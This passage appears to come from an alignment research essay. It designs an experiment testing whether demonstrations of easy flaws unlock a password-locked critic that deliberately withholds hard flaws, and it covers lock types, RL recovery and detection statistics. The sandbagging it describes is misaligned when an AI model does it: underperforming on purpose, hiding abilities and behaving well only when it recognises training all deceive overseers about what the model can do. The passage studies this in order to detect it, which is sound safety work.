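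An experiment could test whether seeding transfers to harder arguments by giving a locked critic abilities that its demonstrations don't cover. Brown and colleagues' locked critic is a good starting point because they already have an unlocked control and a judge whose error rate they can set. The debates would concern data-science projects with planted flaws, rather than health questions. A small trusted model would be able to find and explain the easy flaws, such as copied test samples. The hard flaws would come from several families, including the leak disguised by translation. The small model should miss them in all of, say, 256 attempts, while the unlocked critic finds many. The small model stands in for people who supervise a more capable critic, and the experimenters know the answers only because they planted the flaws.

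Jang and colleagues propose that a good locked model should resist RL, keep its hidden ability, perform normally elsewhere, and underperform in a way that isn't obvious. Their results also suggest what kind of lock to use. On a multiple-choice biology test, one locked model aimed for any wrong answer, and RL raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another aimed for the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. A similar rule for a critic would be to criticise the presentation, which it can do without looking for the flaw. Instructions alone would probably be too weak. On KernelBench, a programming benchmark, a model told to underperform recovered within 100 steps of RL, while a model trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500.

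The experimenters should build two kinds of lock, each with a password that restores full performance. A critic with a broad lock withholds every serious flaw. A critic with a narrow lock withholds only flaws that it expects the small model to miss, which is what worries sceptics of seeding. Demonstrating easy flaws may have no effect on the narrow lock, since that critic already exposes them. The experimenters could therefore run a second version that also demonstrates one family of hard flaws but not the others. This would test Greenblatt's conjecture that catching the critic in one misjudgement can bring out other arguments.

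For each lock, the experiment needs four critics, one for each combination of locked or unlocked and seeded or unseeded. All four then go through the same RL, in debates that include hard flaws, because real training debates would contain such flaws without anyone knowing. A fifth, locked critic should imitate as many critiques as the seeded critics do, but ones that mention nothing serious. This would measure the effect of fine-tuning itself, since the 2024 password experiments showed that any further fine-tuning can disturb a lock slightly.

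The table gives invented detection rates for two clear outcomes after RL.

| Critic | Easy flaws | Hard flaws, if seeding transfers | Hard flaws, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, unseeded | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Unlocked, seeded | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Locked, unseeded | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Locked, seeded | 88% | 52% | 6% |

Let $L_s$ and $L_0$ be the hard-flaw detection rates of the locked critic with and without seeding, and let $U_s$ be the rate of the unlocked, seeded critic. The share of the gap that seeding closes is

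$$t = \frac{L_s-L_0}{U_s-L_0},$$

which is 0.94 in the first outcome and 0.02 in the second. This is an estimate of the transfer term in the earlier coverage model. The comparison uses the unlocked critic that was also seeded because demonstrations can teach a skill as well as remove a lock.

A value near 1 would support transfer, especially with the narrow lock and on families that nobody demonstrated. A value near 0 would refute it for that kind of lock, as long as the password still raises the seeded critic's score on hard flaws. If the password no longer helps, imitation may have damaged the ability, and the critic is no longer withholding anything. If the unseeded locked critic recovers under RL alone, the lock was too weak for the experiment to show anything about seeding.

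Sample size also matters. If two critics each score near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 points with 50 hard flaws and about 3 points with 500.

The experimenters should also measure detection before RL, to see how much seeding achieves on its own. According to MATS, a research fellowship programme, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that SFT alone didn't restore full performance when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, while RL alone almost always led to reward hacking. After RL, the experimenters should repeat the measurement in debates that don't look like training, in case the critic does well only where it recognises training.

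### Why success on familiar flaws is weak evidence

In the table, the locked and seeded critic catches 88% of easy flaws in both outcomes, so a developer would learn nothing about which outcome has occurred from testing it on another 2,000 easy flaws. Catching a single hard flaw would favour transfer by a factor of $0.52/0.06 \approx 8.7$, which would take a developer from even odds to about 90% confidence.

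Testing the critic on easy flaws reveals little because the demonstrations train it on them directly, so it should do well whether or not anything else has changed. New examples of a familiar flaw have the same problem, since a critic that has learnt to report copied test samples will report them in projects it has never seen.

Outside an experiment, the developer has no password and no unlocked copy of the critic, so a poor score on hard flaws might mean only that the flaws are hard. The developer can plant hard flaws and leave some families of them out of the demonstrations to use as a test. But a family used for testing can't also be used for training, and a few families don't make a strong test. Suppose the critic still withholds on a fifth of all families and the developer picks three at random. The critic exposes the flaws in all three with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. To bring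 that below 5%, the developer would have to hold out 14 families. This calculation also assumes that the families people think to plant are typical of those the critic would hide.
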